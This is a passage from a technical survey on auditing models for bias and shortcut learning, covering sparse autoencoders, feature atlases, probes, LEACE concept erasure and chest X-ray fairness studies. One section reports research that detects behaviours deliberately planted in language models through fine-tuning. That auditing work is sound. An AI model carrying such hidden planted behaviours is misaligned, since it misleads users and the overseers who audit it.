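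5. Show a person latent traversals of the coordinates that rank highest in steps 3 and 4. That person decides whether each one is a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

| Dataset | What a classifier should predict | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digit | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
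| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| COVID-19 | Infection, from a chest X-ray | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| ASVspoof | Real or fake speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Good lemon, bad lemon or no lemon | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A person had to view only three coordinates per dataset to find the shortcut. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier, did less well on the celebrity photographs. They highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, and viewers could not have identified gender as the shortcut from those regions.

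Researchers already knew about five of the six shortcuts and had planted two of those themselves. The sixth was the zoom level in the lemon photographs, where bad lemons mostly appeared in close-up. Müller and colleagues don't report how well people spot shortcuts when they don't know what to expect, or how often they would reject a legitimate feature.

A shortcut is correlated with something relevant to the task, so the coordinates can mix the two, as in Träuble and colleagues' experiments. In the X-rays, the coordinate that changed the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs. A person could still notice the position, but could not use that coordinate to measure the position's effect separately.

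The search also covers only the dataset, so it shows that a classifier could predict hair colour from gender, but not whether any particular classifier does.

### Discovering concepts or acting on them

A probe works for a listed attribute such as sex, but nobody can train one for an attribute they haven't thought of, such as the lemons' zoom level. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference explains the conflicting results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs do poorly at detecting or changing a concept the user names in advance, but do well at helping the user learn which concepts matter.

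The negative results come mainly from two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 text tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the language model's own activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute the detection results to lost information, since an SAE only approximates the activations.

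Movva and others looked for concepts that predict how many readers click on a headline. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks and had a language model name them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting alone, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. A similar analysis of the human ratings used to train chatbots showed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

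Peng, Movva and colleagues add that discoveries are easy to check. Suppose an SAE suggests that a hiring model rejects applicants who mention caring for a relative. The auditor can mark every résumé that mentions it and compare their shortlisting rate with that of the other résumés, without using the SAE again. The comparison will show whether the feature missed half of those résumés or had the wrong name.

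This protects an auditor from false discoveries but not from missed ones. SAE features vary between training runs, so an auditor can find more by pooling suggestions from several runs and checking each suggestion directly.

The argument has more support from research on headlines and chatbots than from research on fairness. Peng, Movva and colleagues propose using SAEs to find out what drives high-stakes decisions by language models, but they don't present such an audit. Movva led some of the positive studies they cite. They acknowledge that SAEs are improving at tasks with known concepts.

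### Unexpected correlations in text datasets

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toolkit for this kind of exploration. The language model Llama 3.3 70B reads each document, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) records which of its 65,536 features activate anywhere in the document. The model that reads the documents doesn't have to be the one that wrote them.

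To find correlations, the toolkit computes the normalised pointwise mutual information of each pair of features i and j:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j))

P(i, j) is the share of documents that contain both features. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each feature occurs in 100 of 5,000 comments and both occur in 50, the NPMI is 0.70. The toolkit keeps pairs that have a high NPMI, for example above 0.6, and labels that differ in meaning. The second condition removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

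Jiang and colleagues tested the toolkit by hiding 10 texts with an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The toolkit recovered all the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts found the combinations only when the texts were in certain orders. In a larger test, where 0.5% of the texts were Croatian with emojis, the language model noticed the pattern in only two of ten batches.

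In 5,000 real internet comments, features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion, and a language model's annotations confirmed most of these correlations. The correlations alone don't show whether the comments insult a group or object to the insults.

The high threshold also limits what the toolkit can find. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 comments mention a religion, 500 are offensive, and 200 are in both groups. That is twice the number expected by chance, but the NPMI is only 0.22, so the filter would discard the pair.

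The most complete example traced a correlation in training data to a model's behaviour. In 10,000 of the examples used to train the chatbot Tulu-3, mathematical prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase. The model used it most on questions with several parts and a named character, even in some programming tasks. A language model asked to look for correlations in the same data had missed this one. An auditor could look for a social bias in the same way, by finding a correlation in the training data and then testing the model on new cases.

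Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens used in a related task, which was to find what distinguishes one model's answers from those of others. Comparing one model with nine others took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25 to 28 million with language models alone. Comparing only two models took 0.7 million with the SAE and 1.3 to 1.7 million without it. These counts exclude training the SAE, which came pretrained from Goodfire.

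The SAE was cheaper but not always more accurate. It scored 0.75 at identifying the genre of a set of film descriptions, while asking GPT-5 directly scored 0.90.

### Reading a new model with reference feature atlases

A new SAE for every model means naming thousands of features again each time. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, name most of them once and reuse them:

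1. Four reference models read the same texts. A single encoder turns their combined activations into one sparse code z with 65,536 possible features, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs its activations from that code.
2. Language models describe the features, and researchers check the descriptions. The result is the atlas.
3. A new model reads a set of ordinary texts, along with the reference models. The auditor fits a linear decoder D that predicts the new model's activations h from the existing code z.
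4. The size of each column of D shows how strongly the new model's activations depend on a feature that already has a name.
5. The part that the atlas can't predict, h − Dz, is the residual. A second, smaller SAE looks for features in it, and these need new names.

The code z comes from the reference models, so if the atlas feature for "woman" is active on a résumé, those models have detected a woman, but the new model may not have. Wu and Che therefore require further evidence about the new model, such as a large column in D or an effect on its behaviour.

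They tested the residual on two open language models, Mistral and Qwen. For each model, they used an atlas built without that model. They trained each model to promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features by how much more active each was on answers with the planted behaviour than on ordinary answers. The table compares the atlas with an SAE trained on the new model alone and with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models together.

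| Method | Training data for each new model | Average rank of the planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 |
| Atlas and residual | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 |

The atlas gave a rank of 1 on both models, but Wu and Che tested the other two methods only on Mistral. The table leaves out the one-time training of the atlas, which used up to 150 million tokens.

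No behaviour had been planted in Qwen, but its residual contained features for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest and law-and-order arguments. Wu and Che stress that this describes Qwen only in comparison with the four models in its atlas, all trained by Western organisations. Models in a different panel might have shared these features.

A feature in the residual may also reflect a poor fit. In the main reconstruction test, the atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's. Even for the reference models, it left 31 to 53% unexplained.

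Planted behaviours are easier to detect than social bias. The altered models showed each behaviour on every test prompt, in distinctive words, and no reference model shared it. Wu and Che also knew which answers to compare. A social bias may change only a few decisions in a hundred, without distinctive wording, and the reference models may have learned it from similar text. If all four associate nursing with women, that association becomes part of the atlas's baseline and won't show up in the residual. Wu and Che suggest training a model to refuse requests from one group more often and checking whether the atlas reveals it, but leave this to future work.

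### Audits without demographic records

An auditor without demographic records can measure a gap between groups by predicting group membership, as Lafargue and colleagues did for photographs, or by using a latent coordinate as a stand-in. Errors in the prediction or the stand-in distort the measured gap.

Suppose a model shortlists 60% of men and 40% of women, there are equal numbers of each, and the coordinate for sex is right for 90% of people in both groups, with errors unrelated to the decision. Among people the coordinate marks as men, the shortlisting rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. Among those it marks as women, the rate is 42%. The gap therefore appears to be 16 points instead of 20. Under the same assumptions, if the coordinate's accuracy is *a*, the measured gap is 2*a* − 1 times the true gap.

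An auditor who knows the accuracy can correct for the shrinkage, but measuring the accuracy requires labels. With 400 labelled people, the auditor would know the accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, which would put the true gap between about 19 and 22 points. Identifiability can reduce the number of labels an audit needs, but the auditor still needs some to name the coordinate and measure its errors. The labelled people should include both people the model shortlisted and people it rejected, so that the auditor can check that the errors don't depend on the decision.

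### Sensitive data under the amended EU AI Act

European data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026.

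The original exception covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. Since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, it has also covered organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may process such data only as far as strictly necessary, and must meet several conditions at once. One is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not serve the purpose effectively. The strict necessity requirement was in dispute, and negotiators restored it in the provisional deal described in Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

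Collecting every applicant's ethnicity could be harder to justify under the strict necessity test if a latent audit can find the same bias with fewer ethnicity labels. Such an audit still needs some labels, so a company could argue that a small labelled sample is strictly necessary. If it is, Article 4a would permit the company to process the sample, but the company would still have to find people willing to disclose their ethnicity.

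## Testing whether a prediction uses an attribute that is encoded

An auditor who has found and named a coordinate that encodes sex still has to test whether the model's prediction depends on it. Much of the evidence on such dependence comes from chest X-rays, because large public collections include patients' sex, age and sometimes race alongside their diagnoses.

### What a successful probe shows

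A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen representation. To probe a disease model for race, an auditor removes the model's last layer, freezes the rest, and trains a new last layer to predict race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that the new layer learns its own weights, which may have nothing in common with those of the disease layer it replaced.

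Their example of the problem uses coloured shapes described by two features, x₁ and x₂. A network has learned to predict colour, and an auditor wants to know whether it uses shape. The formulas below are one way to construct their three scenarios.

| Scenario | Colour depends on | Shape depends on | Can a probe read shape? | Does the colour prediction depend on shape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate features | x₁ | x₂, which the network discards | No | No |
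| B: shared features | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Yes | No |
| C: correlated tasks | x₁ + x₂ | almost the same sum | Yes | The two cannot be told apart |

In scenario B, the sum and the difference can be independent, just as u and v were for the hiring score. The probe then predicts shape perfectly from the same two features that determine colour, although shape has no bearing on colour. A successful probe rules out scenario A but cannot distinguish B from C. Glocker and colleagues compare probing to a medical test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, because it flags every model that uses the attribute and an unknown number that don't.

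They demonstrated this on 127,118 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The table gives the AUC for recognising each racial group from four frozen networks.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
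| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs of everyday objects was never trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to extract race for diagnosis. Yet a probe can predict race from its representations about as well as from those of the disease models. A probe AUC of 0.78 on a disease model is therefore no evidence that diagnosis depends on race. An auditor who reports a probe's accuracy should also report its accuracy on an unrelated network and an untrained one.

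Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs of scenario C by training one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC for detecting a healthy X-ray was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the disease-only network, so explicit training on sex and race did not help diagnosis. The joint network's average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of a probe on the disease-only network. This suggests that the disease-only network did not already contain all the useful racial information, which could otherwise have explained the lack of improvement.

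Principal component analysis of the joint network gave similar results. Sex dominated the first direction, which captures the most variation, disease dominated the second, and race dominated the third and fourth. In the disease-only network, neither sex nor race showed an obvious pattern in any of the first four directions, although younger patients clustered near the "healthy" end. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports the same kind of inspection for a chest X-ray foundation model, a general-purpose network that developers adapt to many tasks. Men and women differed visibly in all four of that model's main directions.

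Principal components show only the directions in which the representation varies most, and a prediction can depend on a direction with little variation. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease model used race, but they warned that visual inspection can miss weak associations. The model's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were also slightly shifted for Black patients, and it detected the condition less well in them.

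### Reading the prediction weights

If the last layer is linear, an auditor can inspect it directly. The score is

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

and the average difference in score between women and men is the sum, over all coordinates, of the weight times the difference in group averages:

E[s | woman] − E[s | man] = Σⱼ wⱼ (E[zⱼ | woman] − E[zⱼ | man])

Each term is one coordinate's contribution to the difference. A nonzero total does not prove that the model uses sex, because even a perfect disease score differs between groups if one group has the disease more often.

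Individual weights are harder to interpret. The hiring score that equals qualification q can be written as 0.71u + 0.71v, so an auditor who mistakes v for the group trait finds a large weight on it, even though the score depends only on q. Weights are also ambiguous when two coordinates are exact copies, because (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all give the same predictions.

The formula also compares only averages. If women's scores are more spread out than men's but have the same mean, the difference is zero, even though women receive extreme scores more often. When the last part of the model is a neural network, a coordinate has no single weight, because its effect depends on the values of the other coordinates.

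### Subtracting an attribute from the representation

A more direct test removes the attribute's information and measures what happens to the predictions. Kim and colleagues used residualization, which works as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each coordinate of the representation x from the attribute a. Call the fitted values x̂(a).
2. Subtract them: x̃ = x − x̂(a).
3. Train a new linear classifier for the disease on x̃.
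4. Compute the dependence, AUC(x) − AUC(x̃).

For a two-valued attribute such as sex, the subtraction removes the difference between the two groups' averages.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a form of concept erasure that does not need to know each person's attribute once it has been fitted. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure, and the formula is

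r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, P picks out the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and women average 0.6 higher on the first coordinate and 0.8 higher on the second. The direction that covaries with sex is (0.6, 0.8). A woman at (1, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along this direction. LEACE subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Residualization subtracts only the average for women, (0.3, 0.4), and leaves (0.7, 1.6). Both methods give women and men the same average, but LEACE also removes all variation along the direction, including differences among women.

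Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can predict the attribute no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because, for the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at that group's mean. If the means are all equal, the classifier can therefore do no better than if it gave everyone the prediction it makes at the shared mean. Among all linear edits that make the means equal, LEACE changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance.

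#### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

Suppose every man has the value 0 on some coordinate, while half the women have −1 and half have +1. Both groups average 0, so neither method changes anything and a linear classifier learns nothing about sex. But a classifier that checks whether the value is 0 identifies everyone's sex correctly.

Real networks contain such patterns. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase age, race and sex together from two frozen image networks. BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images and their captions, and RAD-DINO on chest X-rays. The table shows how well a linear probe and a small neural network could still predict each attribute, as an AUC averaged over its categories.

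| Network | Attribute | Linear probe, before → after | Neural network, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP | Sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

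After linear erasure, a neural network could still identify sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's representations. Even the linear probe stayed above chance, possibly because Askari and Golnari fitted the erasure to single X-rays but probed averages over each patient's X-rays. An auditor can therefore draw conclusions from linear erasure only about predictors that use the representation linearly.

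### Controls and refitted classifiers

Almost any edit to a network harms its performance somewhat, so a test of whether a model uses an attribute needs a control. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models and compared this with erasing random directions. LLaMA 7B's error was 0.69 bits per byte of text both without any edit and with random erasure, 1.73 with LEACE, and 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates. An auditor who relied on the older method would therefore have overestimated how much the model uses parts of speech.

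The same research supports the distinction between encoding and use. In the language model BERT, erasing part-of-speech information reduced the accuracy of its predictions most at layer 11, but linear probes recovered that information best at earlier layers.

An auditor also has to choose whether to keep the original classifier after the erasure or train a new one. Belrose and colleagues predicted people's professions from short biographies and measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession. With the original classifier, erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

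After erasing an attribute from a representation, an auditor can keep the original classifier to test whether the deployed model relies on the attribute, or refit the classifier to test whether an equally good model could do without it. The results can differ. For example, a lender's score might rely heavily on sex even though income would serve just as well. Erasing sex would then change many of the original classifier's decisions, while a refitted classifier could use income instead and perform just as well. Kim and colleagues refitted their classifiers, so the small effects they found show that a linear classifier can manage without an attribute, but not that every existing classifier ignores it.

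### Twenty-four attributes in chest X-rays

Kim and colleagues measured dependence on 24 attributes: sex, age, race, body mass index and 20 medical conditions recorded in the patients' hospital files. They tested each attribute on 10 X-ray findings and six frozen networks, for a total of 1,440 combinations. The table shows some of the averages. Encoding is the AUC of a linear probe, except for age, where it is the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

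| Attribute | Rank by dependence | Encoding | Average strength of association with findings | Loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2 | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | 3 | 0.555 (R²) | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 4 | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 5 | 0.672 | 0.282 | 0.009 |
| Race (Black or White) | 14 | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
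| Sex | 21 | 0.942 | 0.091 | under 0.001 |

The strength of association comes from odds ratios. If 40 of 100 patients with heart failure have fluid in the lungs, their odds of having it are 40/60, or 0.67. If 20 of 100 other patients have it, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.67/0.25 = 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 0.98. Kim and colleagues took the logarithm's absolute value, so a condition that halves the odds counts as much as one that doubles them.

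This single number explained 50.6% of the variance in dependence across the 1,440 combinations. For the 22 attributes with two values, adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The choice of network also made little difference to how the attributes ranked, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of networks.

Hospital files can create a circular association, because an X-ray that suggests heart failure may lead a doctor to record heart failure. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 19 attributes that doctors do not diagnose from chest images. The relationship was nearly the same, but its strength varied between findings. A formula fitted to nine findings and tested on the tenth predicted the dependence better than a simple average in only six of ten cases. Kim and colleagues recommend that hospitals calculate their own odds ratios and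 use them to decide which attributes to examine first.

Removing the attributes that mattered most did not make the classifiers' accuracy more equal. When Kim and colleagues subtracted heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, average AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between sexes and between age groups stayed the same on average. Subtracting race along with the two heart conditions widened the racial gap in AUC from 0.071 to 0.079, because losing cardiac information reduced AUC more for some groups than for others.

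Kim and colleagues also examined CheXzero, a network that learned from X-rays and radiologists' written reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had found that CheXzero missed disease more unequally across groups than three radiologists did, and suggested this might be because it strongly encodes demographics. When Kim and colleagues subtracted race, CheXzero's AUC fell by 0.0013, while its racial gap was 0.059. CheXzero had trained on X-rays from the same collection, so this was not an independent test.

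### How erasure can lower accuracy without use

Kim and colleagues caution that a drop in AUC shows statistical dependence but does not establish that the model relies on the attribute itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for this caution in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which is that erasing an attribute associated with the disease can worsen a score that never used it.

Suppose two groups of patients are equally large, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 are ill. A score averages 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones in both groups, so it depends only on illness. The average score is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. Residualization subtracts 0.3 from every score in group 1 and adds 0.3 to every score in group 0, which makes both averages 0.5.

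| Patients | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, group 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Healthy, group 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Ill, group 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Healthy, group 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The difference between the average scores of ill patients in group 1 and healthy patients in group 0 has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, and these patients form 64% of all pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. If individual scores vary around the averages with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.67.

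He and colleagues prove that retraining cannot fully repair this. If the attribute and the disease are associated, a linear score computed from the erased representation cannot both separate ill from healthy patients and have the same average in both attribute groups among patients with the same disease status.

The experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The classifiers predicted pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Erasing the tube information with LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUC from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the linear classifier's drop in AUC came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one.

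This offers another explanation for part of Kim and colleagues' main result. Odds ratios may predict the loss of AUC partly because erasure lowers AUC more when the association is stronger, whether or not the classifier uses the attribute. However, their associations were much weaker than the one between chest tubes and pneumothorax. A formula from He and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the forced loss for a score with an AUC of 0.80, a finding present in half the patients and an attribute present in a third. The loss is about 0.002 for an odds ratio of 1.47, which corresponds to the average for heart failure, and about 0.018 for an odds ratio of 3. The forced loss could explain a large drop for the findings most closely tied to heart failure, but probably only part of the average drop.

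The low figure for sex is easier to interpret because sex had little association with these findings. Erasing it therefore caused almost no unavoidable loss, and using it could barely improve a refitted classifier.

An auditor can reduce the forced loss by erasing the attribute separately among patients with and without the disease. In a modified version of LEACE, He and colleagues equalized the attribute groups' averages within each disease status, using the same edit for all patients. On the New Zealand X-rays, the linear classifier's AUC was then 0.865 instead of 0.731. They designed the method to protect privacy, but it also suits an audit because it tests what the attribute contributes beyond its association with the disease. The method needs enough patients with each combination of attribute and disease status, and each fold of their data had only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax.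 Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the benefit appeared mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated.

### Evidence that encoding goes with larger gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, reached a more worrying conclusion about encoding. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from the Boston collection that Kim and colleagues used, varying the disease, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a linear probe could read each attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. For networks that predict whether an X-ray is normal, a miss means calling a sick patient healthy.

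Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | Age | 0.82 |
| Normal X-ray | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of correlation to test for shortcuts. But a correlation across networks doesn't show that the encoding causes the gap. For example, a training setting that helps a network extract fine detail might strengthen its encoding of age and also change its errors.

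Yang and colleagues also report some evidence from interventions. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Methods designed to remove shortcuts or protect the worst-served group could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. One of these methods trains a second network to predict the attribute from the representation, while the first learns to make that prediction fail. These methods retrain the whole network, so they may change much besides its encoding of age.

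Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals, in 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute. Choosing the networks that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at those hospitals than choosing the networks with the smallest gaps in the original data. An auditor can reasonably treat strong encoding as a warning sign, even though it doesn't prove that the network uses the attribute.

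Askari and Golnari's erasure experiment isolates the attribute better because the image networks stay frozen. They used LEACE to edit the representations of CheXpert images, trained small neural networks on the edited representations, and again measured how often the predictions called sick patients healthy. The table shows each group's rate minus the rate for the largest group within the same attribute.

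| Group | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

On BiomedCLIP, the reduction for patients under 40 appeared in all three repetitions (95% confidence interval 0.073 to 0.153), but the result for Black patients was too uncertain to rule out no change. For patients over 80, the gap on BiomedCLIP went from −0.027 to +0.035, so erasure turned a small advantage into a small disadvantage. Overall AUC fell by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

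The improvement may be smaller on RAD-DINO because more information about age survived erasure. A neural network could still predict age from RAD-DINO with an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.561 for BiomedCLIP. Askari and Golnari did not test this explanation, and two models are too few to confirm it. They also found a different pattern of gaps in a second X-ray collection and did not combine the two collections.

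### Whether the results conflict

The gaps remained after Kim and colleagues removed demographic information, but some gaps shrank when Askari and Golnari did so. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| Study | Model | What changed | How the study measured gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Frozen networks with linear classifiers | One attribute or a few, removed linearly | Difference in AUC |
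| Yang and colleagues | Networks trained on disease labels | Training method and settings | Difference in error rate at a fixed threshold |
| Askari and Golnari | Frozen networks with small neural networks on top | Age, race and sex, removed together | Difference in error rate at a fixed threshold |

The choice of measure probably matters most. Suppose a network gives each X-ray a "healthy" score and calls a patient healthy if the score exceeds 1. Sick patients over 60 have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the network wrongly clears 16% of them. If all younger patients, sick and healthy, score 0.5 higher, it wrongly clears 31% of the sick ones. The network separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both age groups, so the AUC gap is zero. Erasing age would remove the shift and close the gap in error rates, but leave the AUC gap at zero.

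Kim and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Their gaps for age and race were 0.14 to 0.17 in false-positive rate and specificity, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 in AUC. They reported only how residualization changed the AUC gaps, so it's unclear whether it would have narrowed the larger ones. Glocker and colleagues also found similar AUCs across racial groups but different error rates at a fixed threshold. Those differences disappeared for healthy X-rays in CheXpert when they resampled the test set so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. Some of the gaps therefore come from the mix of patients, and a model can have such gaps without using race.

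Differences between the attributes explain much of the remaining disagreement. Age had a substantial effect in all three studies. It ranked third in Kim and colleagues' test, had one of the highest correlations in Yang and colleagues', and accounted for Askari and Golnari's clearest improvement. Sex mattered little to the linear classifiers, and the gaps between the sexes in Askari and Golnari's study were close to zero before and after erasure.

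The evidence on race is less consistent. Removing race hardly affected accuracy or the AUC gap in Kim and colleagues' study, and Askari and Golnari's result is too uncertain to settle the question. Yang and colleagues' correlation of 0.71 came from networks trained end to end on disease labels. Such networks might use race in ways that a linear classifier on a frozen network does not. To test this, researchers would have to erase race from these networks, keep the original last layer, and measure both AUC and error rates.

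None of these tests determines whether a dependence is unfair. For example, younger patients are healthier on average, so some use of age may be medically justified.

### What identifiable factors would add

Linear erasure removes everything that varies with an attribute along the erased directions, including legitimate information. Suppose a hiring score equals q, and past discrimination has left q and the group trait g with a correlation of 0.3. Erasing g with LEACE leaves q − 0.3g, whose correlation with q is 0.95. The score gets worse, so an auditor might conclude that the score depended on g. If q and g were available as separate coordinates, the auditor could set g to its average for everyone, and the score would not change.

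Separate coordinates would also help with nonlinear information. If one coordinate follows sex and the others do not, holding that coordinate constant removes the linear and nonlinear patterns in it. A classifier might still guess sex from the other coordinates, because factors such as body size are correlated with sex. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Knowing that process may make it possible to cut the links between the attribute and the data. A structurally identifiable representation would supply part of this knowledge.

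The benefit depends on recovering the true factors, and the attributes that most need this test are correlated with the outcome. Träuble and colleagues showed that such correlations lead unsupervised methods towards coordinates that mix factors. An auditor who set a mixed coordinate to its average would remove some legitimate information along with the attribute, much as LEACE does.

None of the chest X-ray experiments described here used representations with an identifiability guarantee. Kim and colleagues suggest using causal or invariant representation learning to remove the nonlinear information that their method left behind, but did not evaluate this. Creager and colleagues came close to the proposed test when they deleted the coordinate for shape, but they had used labels to assign shape to that coordinate, so their experiment did not test whether a method can recover an attribute's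 factor without labels.

The sparse autoencoders of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello provide a more direct comparison. The results so far are discouraging, because the versions designed to be more identifiable were worse than the ordinary one at removing a spurious cue.

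## Changing one factor and comparing the predictions

Erasing an attribute shows how well a model performs without it, but not whether a particular applicant would have received a different decision if their sex or race had been different.

The simplest test changes only the sensitive input. In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare a model's predictions before and after such a change. They count the model as fair if the two distributions of predictions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Without that tolerance, a model that rated men at 73% and women at 73.5% would count as unfair.

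A hiring model that never receives the applicant's sex passes this test automatically, even if it relies on proxies. A fuller test would also change whatever the applicant's sex had influenced, such as the hobbies on a résumé. The auditor needs a model of which factors influence which others to run that test.

### Structural causal models and counterfactual fairness

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of unobserved background variables, observed variables, and an equation for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and its background variables. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant, as when an experimenter assigns a treatment.

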